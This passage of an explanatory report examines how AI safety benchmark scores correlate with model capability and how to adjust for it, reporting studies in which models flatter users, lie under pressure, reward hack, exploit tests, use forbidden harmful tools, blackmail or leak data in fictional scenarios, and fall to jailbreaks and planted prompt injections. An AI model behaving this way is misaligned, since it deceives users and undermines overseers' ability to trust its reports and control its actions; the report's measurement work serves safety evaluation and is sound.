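Once the correlation is known, the slope adds only information about how widely the scores vary. The commenter suggested reporting either the correlation and the variance of the safety scores, or the slope alone, because a benchmark is useful for safetywashing only if its score rises a lot when capability does.

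One author replied that they had focused on correlations to have a standard measure across benchmarks, and had not thought much about whether slopes would be better. The author agreed that variance was the more natural way to put the point. If scores barely vary among models of very different capability, targeted safety work will usually stand out, even when the correlation is high. The author added that this isn't always true, and that scores can vary little for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality.

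The two measures can be far apart. In a made-up example, five models have capability scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

| Capability score | Benchmark P | Benchmark Q |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 70.0% | 40% |
| −1 | 70.1% | 58% |
| 0 | 70.2% | 55% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 75% |
| 2 | 70.4% | 72% |

Benchmark P has a perfect rank correlation with capability, but its score rises only 0.1 percentage points per unit of capability. Benchmark Q has a lower rank correlation, 0.8, but its score rises 8.1 points per unit. If a developer's safety work adds 2 points on P, the gain is five times the gap between the weakest and strongest models' scores, which is too large to mistake for an effect of capability. On Q, a quarter of a unit of capability would produce the same gain. P is therefore better for detecting the effects of safety work, although the correlations alone would suggest Q.

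The slope has to come from the raw scores, because Ren and colleagues standardise their safety scores, which gives every benchmark the same spread and removes the information the commenter wanted. The formula also applies to ordinary correlations, while the study reports rank correlations. It makes sense to report both the rank correlation and the slope in percentage points. For example, most models in the study scored close to 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral choices, so its correlation of 46.7% among chat models reflects differences too small to matter much.

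### Does it matter where a safety gain comes from?

One objection is that a safety gain is still a gain if it comes from capability. A model that gives fewer false medical answers is less dangerous to patients, whether its developer worked on honesty or just trained a larger model. On this view, a high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability is good news, because it means the problem is disappearing as models improve.

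Ren and colleagues accept that more capable models can be more truthful and less prone to accidents. But they argue that safety research should aim for *differential* progress, meaning technical improvements that help safety more than they help a model's other properties. Developers have strong commercial reasons to increase capability anyway, so problems that capability solves will shrink without help from safety researchers, who could use their limited time and computing power on problems that will persist. Higher capability also brings new dangers, such as greater knowledge of weapons, so a rise in truthfulness doesn't mean that overall risk has fallen.

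This is a good argument about what researchers should work on, and it also applies to judging developers. It is weaker for a hospital that only needs a model to give few false answers.

Another commenter on the forum post argued that a high correlation could come partly from safety work, because more capable models usually come out later, when developers know more about safety training and may use more of it. The commenter added that if future developers remove dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, tests of that knowledge might start to correlate positively with capability. An author agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal link and depend on the choice of models. The author thought the method made most sense among models trained with the same techniques, or even within one family.

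The figures for base models help answer this objection for some benchmarks. Base models haven't gone through chat training, where developers do much of their safety work, so if that work explained the high correlations, they should largely vanish among base models. Instead they stay at 70.3% for ETHICS and 69.7% for TruthfulQA, and are higher than among chat models for QuALITY and BBQ Disambiguated. Capability therefore probably explains most of the correlation for these four benchmarks. The question remains open for Chatbot Arena, which has no figure for base models.

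The objection will matter more if safety researchers succeed. The authors say in their post that ideal training methods would tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that stronger models automatically become safer. A benchmark for such a property would correlate strongly with capability *because of* safety work, and adjusting for capability would hide some of that work.

### What the authors recommend

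Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its capability correlation, and that researchers recheck these correlations regularly because new training methods can change them. They want designers to look for safety properties that don't simply follow capability, for instance by testing honesty or calibration separately instead of combining them with factual accuracy as "truthfulness." They also say developers should claim a safety improvement only when they have made differential progress, and shouldn't support the claim with benchmarks that correlate highly with capability.

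They considered the milder remedy of keeping the benchmarks but agreeing on how to use them, for example by comparing safety methods only on the same underlying model. They doubt that such norms last. Early research on how well image models handle corrupted pictures used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work drifted towards metrics that didn't. They think that once a benchmark becomes popular, the pressure to raise its score by any means is too strong, so the control has to be built into the benchmark.

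The recommendations cover only benchmarks whose scores researchers try to improve. They exclude "diagnostic" benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached a dangerous level of some ability. A diagnostic test of bomb-making knowledge, for example, is supposed to track capability in its field.

### Newer models

The closest later study to Ren and colleagues' is by Desai and colleagues (September 2026). They ran 53 open and closed models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and kept 48 after removing those that were saturated or sensitive to formatting. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is meant to measure and compared rank correlations within and between groups, rather than computing a capability score. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group, though for privacy and unsafe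 behaviour the correlation with capability was negative.

They also tested, for each pair of benchmarks, whether one ability score per model could predict individual answers on both, or whether each benchmark needed its own score. They measured prediction quality on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.012 when one benchmark was about ethics and the other about capability, the same as for two capability benchmarks. The improvement was 0.062 when a test of refusing harmful requests was paired with a test of wrongly refusing harmless ones. Models' answers to ethics questions thus reflected much the same ability as their answers to ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions.

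BBQ accuracy again looked like a measure of reasoning. On average, its correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval, 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. Their findings held in separate analyses of the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it, so the problem that Ren and colleagues described isn't limited to the open models of early 2024.

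In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed how 134 models' scores on eight safety benchmarks relate to one another. A single "safety" factor explained only 47% of the differences between models. They needed three factors, for strictness in refusing, truthfulness and harm that depends on context, to explain 77%. Truthfulness and strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). A developer that leads on TruthfulQA may therefore rank anywhere on refusing harmful requests, and averaging the two scores would mix one that tends to follow capability with one that measures something else.

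Results are mixed for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of answering questions. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks, found that models better at following instructions generally acted more safely. The trend was clearest among closed models, but the paper gives both capability and safety tuning as likely reasons and doesn't establish how much each contributed. *PropensityBench* found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Chatbot Arena ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest Arena ratings but was among the models most likely to use dangerous tools.

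*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models apply human rights to people's lives, covers some of the newest models, including more than one from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the benchmark's own measure of capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest capability score of the 15 models but was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 points lower.

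## Risky behaviours that grow with capability or ignore it

Some safety scores fall as models become more capable, and others hardly change. The table lists the main negative correlations that Ren and colleagues found among the 26 chat models they studied in 2024. A higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What lowers the score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
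|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Knowing facts useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Knowing facts useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% | −85.7% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Knowing facts useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harming others in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
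| TAP jailbreaks | Giving harmful help when another model keeps rewording the request | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Giving harmful help when a person has disguised the request | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Giving harmful help when a computed string of text follows the request | −28.4% | −9.2% |

The figures lower in the table are weak evidence. By the approximation used earlier, the 95% interval for sycophancy runs from −84% to −37%, but the intervals for human-written and GCG jailbreaks both include zero.

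Ren and colleagues describe the MACHIAVELLI and jailbreak correlations as low. That makes sense for their purpose, because a developer can't pass off capability as safety when capability lowers the score. But in a comparison of developers, a strong negative correlation distorts the ranking as much as a strong positive one.

### Why the scores fall

Ren and colleagues explain only the WMDP result, which they consider obvious because the benchmark counts a kind of capability against the model.

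Sycophancy is harder to explain. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises earlier research in which sycophancy grew with model size and with training on human feedback. People may give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, and training would then reinforce agreement. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation, −65.6%, among base models, which haven't had chat training. A base model continues a text in the most likely way, and a stronger one may be better at inferring from the user's words which answer the user would like.

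Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse. A weak model may lose track of the more elaborate ones, which can include a fictional character to play and a list of rules to follow. It may also fail to write anything harmful enough for the jailbreak to count as successful. In MACHIAVELLI's games, a stronger player may be better at identifying which betrayals would help it. These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them. It also found few major differences between models' MACHIAVELLI scores, so the correlation with capability has little practical effect on a comparison.

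### More able to do harm, or more inclined to

WMDP measures the hazardous knowledge a model could contribute to an attack, but not whether the model would share it. The sycophancy test measures a tendency, since a model that flatters its users could usually have given them its own answer. Jailbreak tests measure both capability and tendency, because a model gives a harmful reply only if it fails to refuse and is able to help.

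*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) separately measured models' ability and tendency to reward hack, which means exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. It measured ability by how well a model could reason about the program that scored it, and tendency by how often the model cheated. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, scored only 0.10 on reasoning and cheated in 8% of cases. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest reasoning score, 0.82, but cheated less often than the other chat-trained models, in 48% of cases. The paper suggests that safety training partly suppressed cheating that the model was able to do.

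The distinction affects what a falling score implies about a developer. Hazardous knowledge comes with general knowledge unless the developer removes it. A growing tendency to flatter or cheat more likely comes from how the developer trained the model, although the sycophancy of base models shows that some of it can arise before fine-tuning.

### Correlations that changed sign

Researchers noticed that some safety scores fell as models got larger before they had a standard way to measure the decline. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write large sets of test questions and found that larger models more often repeated a user's views. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest launched the same year, offered money for tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. This pattern became commonly known as "inverse scaling".

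*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, TruthfulQA, on which larger models at first did worse because they repeated common misconceptions more often. Still larger models then reversed the trend, so by 2024 the correlation between capability and TruthfulQA scores was strongly positive. One plausible explanation is that small models hadn't learned the misconceptions, larger ones had, and the largest had also learned that they were false. Chat training probably helped, but it can't have caused the whole reversal, because the correlation is also strongly positive among base models.

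Jailbreak resistance may be changing in the same way. Wang and colleagues put 50 forbidden requests to each model in three disguises. Resistance correlated with capability at +0.08 across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and at +0.34 (95% interval, 0.03 to 0.60) across 41 models after they added newer ones. The prompts and the capability measure differ from those in the 2024 study, so the results are only loosely comparable with it, and the rise between the two panels is small enough that it could be due to chance. But developers have had strong reasons to train their newest models against known jailbreaks, which would raise the correlation.

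The sign of a correlation therefore has to come from models like the ones being compared, not from an older study.

### Lying as distinct from being wrong

MASK separates honesty from accuracy by asking about the same fact with and without pressure to lie. A pressured prompt might ask for a press statement that would be more persuasive if some statistic were different. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the fact three times, plus two related questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. MASK counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. A false belief lowers only the accuracy score.

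Ren, Agarwal and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 such items. In the ten results they list individually, the share of items on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, the rank correlation with training compute was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty. The researchers concluded that differences in honesty probably come from developers' design decisions and later training. When they labelled 150 items by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

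Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. By this definition, a model can't lie on an item where it has no consistent belief, and MASK counts such items as free of lies. Suppose a weak model has consistent beliefs on 50 of 100 items and lies on 20 of them, while a strong model has consistent beliefs on 90 and lies on 36. Both lie on 40% of the items where they have a consistent belief, but their honesty scores are 80% and 64%. This problem arises in practice, since larger models did pass the consistency checks more often. Dividing lies by the number of items with a consistent belief would remove it, and MASK does this in a further analysis of why models lie.

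Deception by AI agents shows no single trend as capability grows. *DecepEval* (2026) compared how often agents deceived in neutral situations and in situations that encouraged deception. With encouragement, stronger models generally deceived less in tasks that used software tools, but slightly more in coding. In long tasks, the rates were often close to 100%, too high to distinguish strong models from weak ones. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had similar rates despite their different capability scores. One theoretical reason to expect deception to grow with capability is that planned deception requires certain skills. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists awareness of one's situation, pursuit of goals and an understanding of what others believe. These skills make deception possible, but they don't determine how often a model will deceive.

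### A choice between two tools

*PropensityBench* is designed to remove ability from the measurement altogether. It gives an agent a task and two tools that could each complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions explain what the harmful tool does, forbid its use and describe the consequences. The safe tool always fails, with an error message that attributes the failure to the computer system, not the agent. Up to 12 messages follow, each adding pressure, for example through a closer deadline or a more senior sender. The model's score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the harmful tool at any point.

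The 12 models used the harmful tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average, with rates from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet in more than 99% of cases, the models could state, when asked, that the tool was forbidden. When the tool had an innocent-sounding name, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the warnings stayed the same.

The paper reports a correlation of about 0.10 with Chatbot Arena ratings. According to the text, this is the correlation between safety and the ratings, but according to a figure caption, it is between the use of harmful tools and the ratings, which would make the correlation with safety negative. Either way it is close to zero, but 12 models are too few to establish that there is no relation. If the text is right, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.50 to 0.64.

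The design may not completely remove the effect of ability either. An agent has to collect information with other tools before it can call the safe tool, but it can call the harmful one without any. A weak agent may turn to the harmful tool partly because it is easier to use. Qwen 3 8B, one of the smallest models in the test, used the harmful tool in 57.8% of scenarios even without pressure.

### Blackmail and leaks

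The 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues also tested whether AI agents would blackmail someone or leak confidential information in fictional scenarios. Each model made 100 such decisions. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of them and o3-mini in 1%.

The correlation between capability and avoiding this behaviour was −0.44 across the first 21 models (95% interval −0.85 to +0.09) and −0.16 across an expanded panel of 40 (−0.54 to +0.22), so neither result rules out a correlation of zero. Among the 19 added models alone, the correlation was +0.07. The difference between the two panels could also be due to chance, since its interval includes zero.

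Among the 20 models that took both tests, capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. The sign of the second correlation remains uncertain, but the interval for the difference between the two excludes zero by a wide margin. At least in this panel, capability therefore related differently to good conduct than to task success.

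### Sycophancy since 2024

Newer studies mostly find little change in sycophancy, although the 2024 correlation would have predicted a rise. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested models that advised people on decisions, and every model gave more arguments for the user's preferred option than against it. The first few models tested were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the upward trend since 2024 has been small and statistically insignificant (p = 0.136). Later models are generally more capable, but release date is only a rough proxy for capability.

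*The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared successive Gemini models. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 62.1% to 91.9%, but the average sycophancy score barely changed, from 1.43 to 1.42. In the generation between them, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model. The paper predicts the same pattern at other developers, but evidence from a single model family can't establish that.

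The sign of the correlation can even reverse with a different task. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) had small open models score pictures of fantasy characters and found that larger models were much less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.96 between the logarithm of a model's size and its rate of sycophancy. The published p-values imply a sample of about six models. Giving an honest score also requires recognizing what is in the picture, which larger models presumably do better.

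*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 gave in to false pressure more often than GPT-4.1, in 18.0% of cases compared with 13.0%. But GPT-4.1 already leaned towards "true" 92.5% of the time before any pressure, which left it little room to agree more. According to the paper, a model can look resistant to sycophancy for this reason alone.

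### Reward hacking

Evidence on reward hacking depends heavily on what counts as a hack. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a specification and some visible tests, then runs hidden tests on the finished program. The "reward hacking gap" is the difference between the visible and hidden test scores. The gap shrinks as MMLU scores rise but doesn't disappear even for the strongest models. A model that programs poorly could also produce a large gap without cheating, by writing code that happens to pass the visible tests but fails on harder cases. Some of the apparent improvement in conduct may therefore just be better programming.

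*EvilGenie* (2025) plotted cheating on programming problems against the share of problems each model solved. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, cheating fell as capability rose. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more on problems with ambiguous instructions. The paper doesn't rule out that stronger models still cheat as often on problems that are hard enough for them. If they do, cheating would fall on a fixed test only because its problems are easier for stronger models.

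Training seems to matter more than general ability in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where agents with software tools had opportunities to take shortcuts:

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 83.2% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |

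Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 completed nearly the same share of tasks, but Gemini's exploit rate was more than seven times Claude's. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9%, while its sibling DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 0.6%. The main difference between the DeepSeek models is that R1-Zero went through additional reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, presents this pair as suggestive evidence about training, but does not infer a general effect of scale from the published rates because they combine different kinds of exploit.

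### When weak models look safe

A model can avoid doing harm because it refuses or because it fails. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful multi-step tasks, doesn't distinguish between the two in its main score. The grader awards points for each part of a task the agent completes, and a lower score is read as safer. An agent that agrees to commit fraud but can't operate the tools therefore looks as safe as one that declines.

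In Wang and colleagues' audit, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, although it was one of the weakest models in the panel. Failure at the harmful tasks may explain part of that score, but Mistral Nemo, which was about as weak, scored only 0.35. The strongest model by published GPQA scores, o3-mini, scored 0.77. Across the 18 models in the audit's main comparison, the rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and published GPQA scores works out at about +0.12, which is too weak to show a clear overall trend.

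Scores on InjecAgent, another test in the audit, can depend heavily on how invalid replies are counted. The test plants an attacker's instructions in the results an agent receives from its tools and checks whether the agent obeys. Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid reply in only 116 of 300 cases and resisted the attack in 32% of those. Counting its invalid replies as safe would raise its score to 74%, and counting them as successful attacks would lower it to 12%. o3-mini gave a valid reply every time and scored 87% under all three rules. More capable models tended to give more valid replies, so the choice of rule also changes the correlation between score and capability.

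The same problem arises with sycophancy. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested two models on 100 hard mathematics problems, each with a misleading hint. GPT-3.5 never adopted the wrong hint, while GPT-5.1 did so 8% of the time. But GPT-3.5 solved only 43% of the problems, against 76% for GPT-5.1, and it was sycophantic on 24–32% of easier questions, so its 0% rate on the hard problems didn't reflect resistance to sycophancy.

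*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, argues that adopting a wrong hint takes skill because the model has to construct a plausible path from its own reasoning to the false answer. Its account of the eight failures doesn't fit this explanation very well. In those cases, GPT-5.1 worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong and then gave the hint's answer anyway, so it didn't need to construct such a path. The easier questions are still good evidence that GPT-3.5 wasn't resistant to hints in general.

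Evaluators can reduce the problem by reporting refusals, failed attempts and completed harm separately. They can also include tasks that every model can complete, so that a low rate of harm is less likely to result from inability.

### What a falling trend does to a ranking

When a safety score falls with capability, the developer of the strongest model starts at a disadvantage, as Birch did on the test of hazardous knowledge. Suppose scores on a sycophancy test fall by 4 points for each unit of capability, and one developer's model is three units ahead of a rival's. The leading developer's safety work would have to be worth 12 points more than the rival's to match the rival's score. The trend also distorts comparisons between a developer's own models. If its next model gains two units of capability and its safety work improves by 5 points, the score still falls by 3, and outsiders may conclude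 that the company has become careless.

One argument for leaving the penalty in place is that the developer chose to build the stronger model, and a model that knows more about weapons is more dangerous however hard its developer worked on safety. On this view, a company that increases a risk should have to do enough extra work to offset it.

This argument is sound for judging how dangerous a model is. A regulator deciding whether to restrict access to a model should look at its raw WMDP score and the safeguards around it, because adjusting the score for capability would hide the knowledge that makes the model dangerous. But the raw score is a poor guide to which developer did more safety work, since a company could rank first just by training weak models.

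## Adjusting a safety score for capability

If scores on a safety benchmark rise or fall with capability, an analyst can remove capability from the comparison by using a metric that doesn't reward it, comparing a model with an earlier version of itself, comparing only models of similar capability, or subtracting the score that a model's capability predicts. The choice depends mostly on what the analyst has access to. Using a different metric requires item-by-item results, and comparing versions of a model requires its weights. Comparing similar models and subtracting the predicted score both work with published scores, but they rely heavily on the capability measure.

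### Metrics that leave accuracy out

Calibration shows how a change of metric can remove capability. A well-calibrated model that reports 70% confidence is right 70% of the time. A common measure of this is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared gap between the model's confidence in its answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two terms:

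Brier score = calibration error + refinement

Both are computed from answers grouped by confidence c, where p is the share of correct answers in each group. The calibration error is the average of (p − c)², and the refinement term is the average of p × (1 − p).

Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and always reports 90% confidence, while another answers 60% correctly and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their Brier scores equal their refinement terms, which are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Judged by Brier score, the first model looks much better calibrated, but only because it is more accurate. Even if it always reported 100% confidence, its calibration error of 0.01 would raise its Brier score only to 0.10, which is still much better than the second model's 0.24.

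Real models show the same pattern. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% between accuracy and the RMS calibration error, which is the square root of the first term alone. Among base models, the figures were 98.6% and 2.5%. The Brier score is still suitable for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, where accuracy hardly changes, but it is misleading for comparing different models.

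The MASK benchmark applies the same idea to honesty, by comparing a model's statements with its own beliefs instead of with the facts. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues designed it partly because developers were using tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty. They cite Anthropic, which in 2023 described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models gave accurate and factual information.

Removing accuracy from a metric doesn't remove every effect of capability. Honesty on MASK still had a correlation of −59.9% with training compute, so an analyst has to check whether even a specially designed metric correlates with capability. The approach also requires a definition of the safety property that makes sense at any level of ability, and results detailed enough to rescore, since nobody can calculate a calibration error from a published accuracy figure. When those conditions hold, this is the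 best of the four methods, because the comparison needs no further correction for accuracy.

### The same model before and after safety training

A second method is to test one model before and after its safety training. Both versions start with the same knowledge, so the change in score comes from the training. For the invented developers Alder and Birch, this test would show that safety training raised both models' scores by the same amount, 8 points.

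Outsiders can compare a model before and after safety training only if the developer releases the weights of both versions, which rules out most frontier models. Even with open weights, the usual comparison is between a base model and its chat version, and chat training does much more than improve safety. Ren and colleagues found that the RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. This suggests that chat training made calibration worse, but it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. To isolate the effect of safety training, an analyst needs the version saved just before that training began.

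Researchers testing a new safety technique have an easier task, because they can apply it themselves. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues applied representation engineering, which directly alters a model's internal activity, and found that it partly improved honesty on MASK.

The method assumes that safety training leaves capability roughly unchanged. If it doesn't, a model can be safer than other models of its new capability without being safer than it was before, or the reverse. Suppose a model scores 70% on a safety test, exactly what its capability predicts. Training then lowers its capability, so its predicted score falls to 60%, while its actual score falls to 66%. The model now scores 6 points higher than predicted, even though its score has dropped by 4 points.

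Research on image recognition has dealt with the same problem. Models that recognise ordinary test photographs well also tend to do well on photographs from a different source. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore separates "effective robustness", which is performance on the new photographs beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts, from "relative robustness", which is how much a technique improves a model's performance on them. A useful technique should have both. Few of the 204 models in the study had both, and none had large amounts of both.

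Before-and-after comparisons also miss safety work done before the first measurement. If a developer removes texts about weapons from the training data, the base model is already safer, so the later gain looks smaller. A model that starts at 97% can gain only 3 points, however good the later training is.

An analyst can also compare a closed model with itself by varying the test conditions. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded against ten frontier models in ten languages, and tested the models on a translated version of MMLU, a general knowledge test. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, MMLU accuracy had a correlation of −0.47 with attack success, so attacks tended to succeed less often where accuracy was higher. After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03.

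General ability in a language therefore didn't explain much of the difference in safety. The averages for individual languages support this. Accuracy was only 1.5 points lower in Spanish than in English, but attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time in Spanish and 34.5% in English. But subtracting the averages also removes much of the variation in ability, which makes any remaining link between ability and safety harder to detect.

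### Models of similar capability

The simplest method that works with published scores is to compare only models within a narrow band of capability. It doesn't require fitting a line or assuming anything about the shape of the relation between capability and safety scores.

Six of the 18 models in Wang and colleagues' main table scored between 45% and 55% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Their balanced accuracy on R-Judge, which measures how well a model tells safe records of AI agents from unsafe ones, ranged from 0.55 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.77 for GPT-4o. Across all 18 models, balanced accuracy rises by about 0.0044 for each GPQA point. The six models' GPQA scores span 6.9 points, so capability accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.22 gap between the best and the worst.

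Wang and colleagues found even larger differences in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks. Three models whose knowledge scores were all about 0.8 standard deviations above average had safety scores of 0.99 (o3-mini), 0.70 (Grok 4.3) and 0.19 (DeepSeek V3). Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both had very high Chatbot Arena ratings, but Claude was much less likely to use harmful tools in *PropensityBench*.

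The band should be narrower when the safety score rises more steeply with capability. If the score rises by 2 points per unit of capability, models in a band three units wide can still differ by 6 points because of capability. But a band narrower than the error in the capability scores is of little use. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than six points wide, so a two-point band around it would include and exclude models largely by chance.

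A narrow band excludes most models. The GPQA band above left out 12 of the 18. A developer with no model in the band drops out of the comparison, and one far ahead of its rivals can be represented only by an older or smaller model. The comparison may then not show what the analyst set out to learn, since a developer's current practices don't necessarily resemble those of two years ago.

Bands are a useful check on more elaborate methods. *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (2026), a study of how well image models cope with changes in picture size, pairs models whose ordinary accuracies lie within a tolerance chosen in advance. It also calculates how far each model departs from the trend (its residual). If a lead appears in the residuals but not among closely matched models, the fitted trend may have caused it.

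### Subtracting the expected score

Regression uses every model in the panel, including those with no close match. The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit a line through the panel, with capability on the horizontal axis and the safety score on the vertical axis. The usual choice is the least-squares line, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances as small as possible.
2. Read off the expected safety score for each model's capability.
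3. Subtract the expected score from the actual one. The result is the model's adjusted score, or residual.

Wang and colleagues' table has enough data for a worked example with R-Judge and GPQA. The regression is a new calculation from their table, not one of their results, and it uses the GPQA scores that the models' providers reported. For the 18 models, the line is

expected balanced accuracy = 0.477 + 0.0044 × GPQA

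with GPQA in percent. It accounts for 37% of the variance in balanced accuracy. Seven of the models illustrate the result:

| Model | GPQA | Balanced accuracy | Expected | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 59.1% | 0.85 | 0.73 | +0.12 |
| Nova Lite | 42.0% | 0.79 | 0.66 | +0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3% | 0.78 | 0.77 | +0.01 |
| o3-mini | 77.2% | 0.76 | 0.81 | −0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 33.2% | 0.70 | 0.62 | +0.08 |
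| GPT-4.1 nano | 50.3% | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.7% | 0.55 | 0.68 | −0.13 |

OpenAI's o3-mini has a higher raw safety score than Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, 0.76 against 0.70. But based on their GPQA scores, o3-mini would be expected to score about 0.81 and Mixtral about 0.62. Since o3-mini is about 0.05 below its expected score and Mixtral is about 0.08 above, Mixtral leads by 0.13 after adjustment.

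This reversal is less certain than it looks in the table. The two models are 0.06 apart in balanced accuracy and 44 points apart on GPQA, so their order changes only if the true slope is above 0.0014. The 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.0013 to 0.0074, which narrowly includes slopes too small to reverse the order. o3-mini also pulls the line towards itself because it is the most capable model in the panel. A line fitted without o3-mini would predict 0.84 for it, and its adjusted score would be −0.08 instead of −0.05.

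A residual also has to be large compared with the scatter of models around the line. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), another study of image models, counts an improvement as significant only if the model scores at least one standard deviation of that scatter above the expected score and also beats the version without the technique. In the R-Judge example, the standard deviation is 0.08. Nova Lite and Llama 3.1 70B are further than that from the line, but o3-mini and Mixtral are not. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold, since about 16% of models would score that far above the line by chance if the scatter were normally distributed.

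A stronger model can keep its lead after adjustment. The same calculation for AgentHarm, where agents receive harmful tasks, gives a slope of only 0.0023 per GPQA point. On this benchmark, o3-mini leads Mixtral by 0.53 before adjustment and 0.43 after. Mixtral's advantage on R-Judge is therefore in recognising unsafe records, and isn't evidence of how willing it is to cause harm.

Regression is the best choice when a panel is large and varied but few models match closely in capability. It assumes that one line fits every model in the panel and that safety effort is unrelated to capability. The second assumption may well be false. If the developers of the most capable models also do the most safety work, subtracting the score expected from capability will remove some of the effect of that work, which is what the analyst wanted to measure.

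Dividing the safety score by the capability score can rank models in the opposite order from comparing each safety score with the score expected at that capability. Suppose the expected safety score is 1.5 × capability − 50. A model with capability 80 and safety 70 matches its expected score and has a ratio of 0.875. A second model with capability 90 and safety 80 has a better ratio, 0.889, but it is 5 points below its expected score of 85.

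*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) ran into this problem when comparing earlier and later checkpoints of image models. Robustness rose with checkpoint maturity when measured as a ratio, with a correlation of +0.978, but fell when measured as a residual, with correlations between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models set the baseline. Later checkpoints improved on unfamiliar images, but more slowly than the general trend predicted. The paper uses the residuals only as a check on its main results, partly because the accuracy of its own 24 baseline models ranged only from 82.5% to 89.3%, which is too narrow to estimate the trend line reliably.

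### Partial rank correlation

A residual can reflect something stable about a model or just noise in one test. Comparing residuals from two safety tests can help distinguish between these. If the same models do better than expected on both tests, noise is a less likely explanation.

A partial correlation measures this agreement. For two safety tests x and y and a capability score z, the standard formula is

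partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

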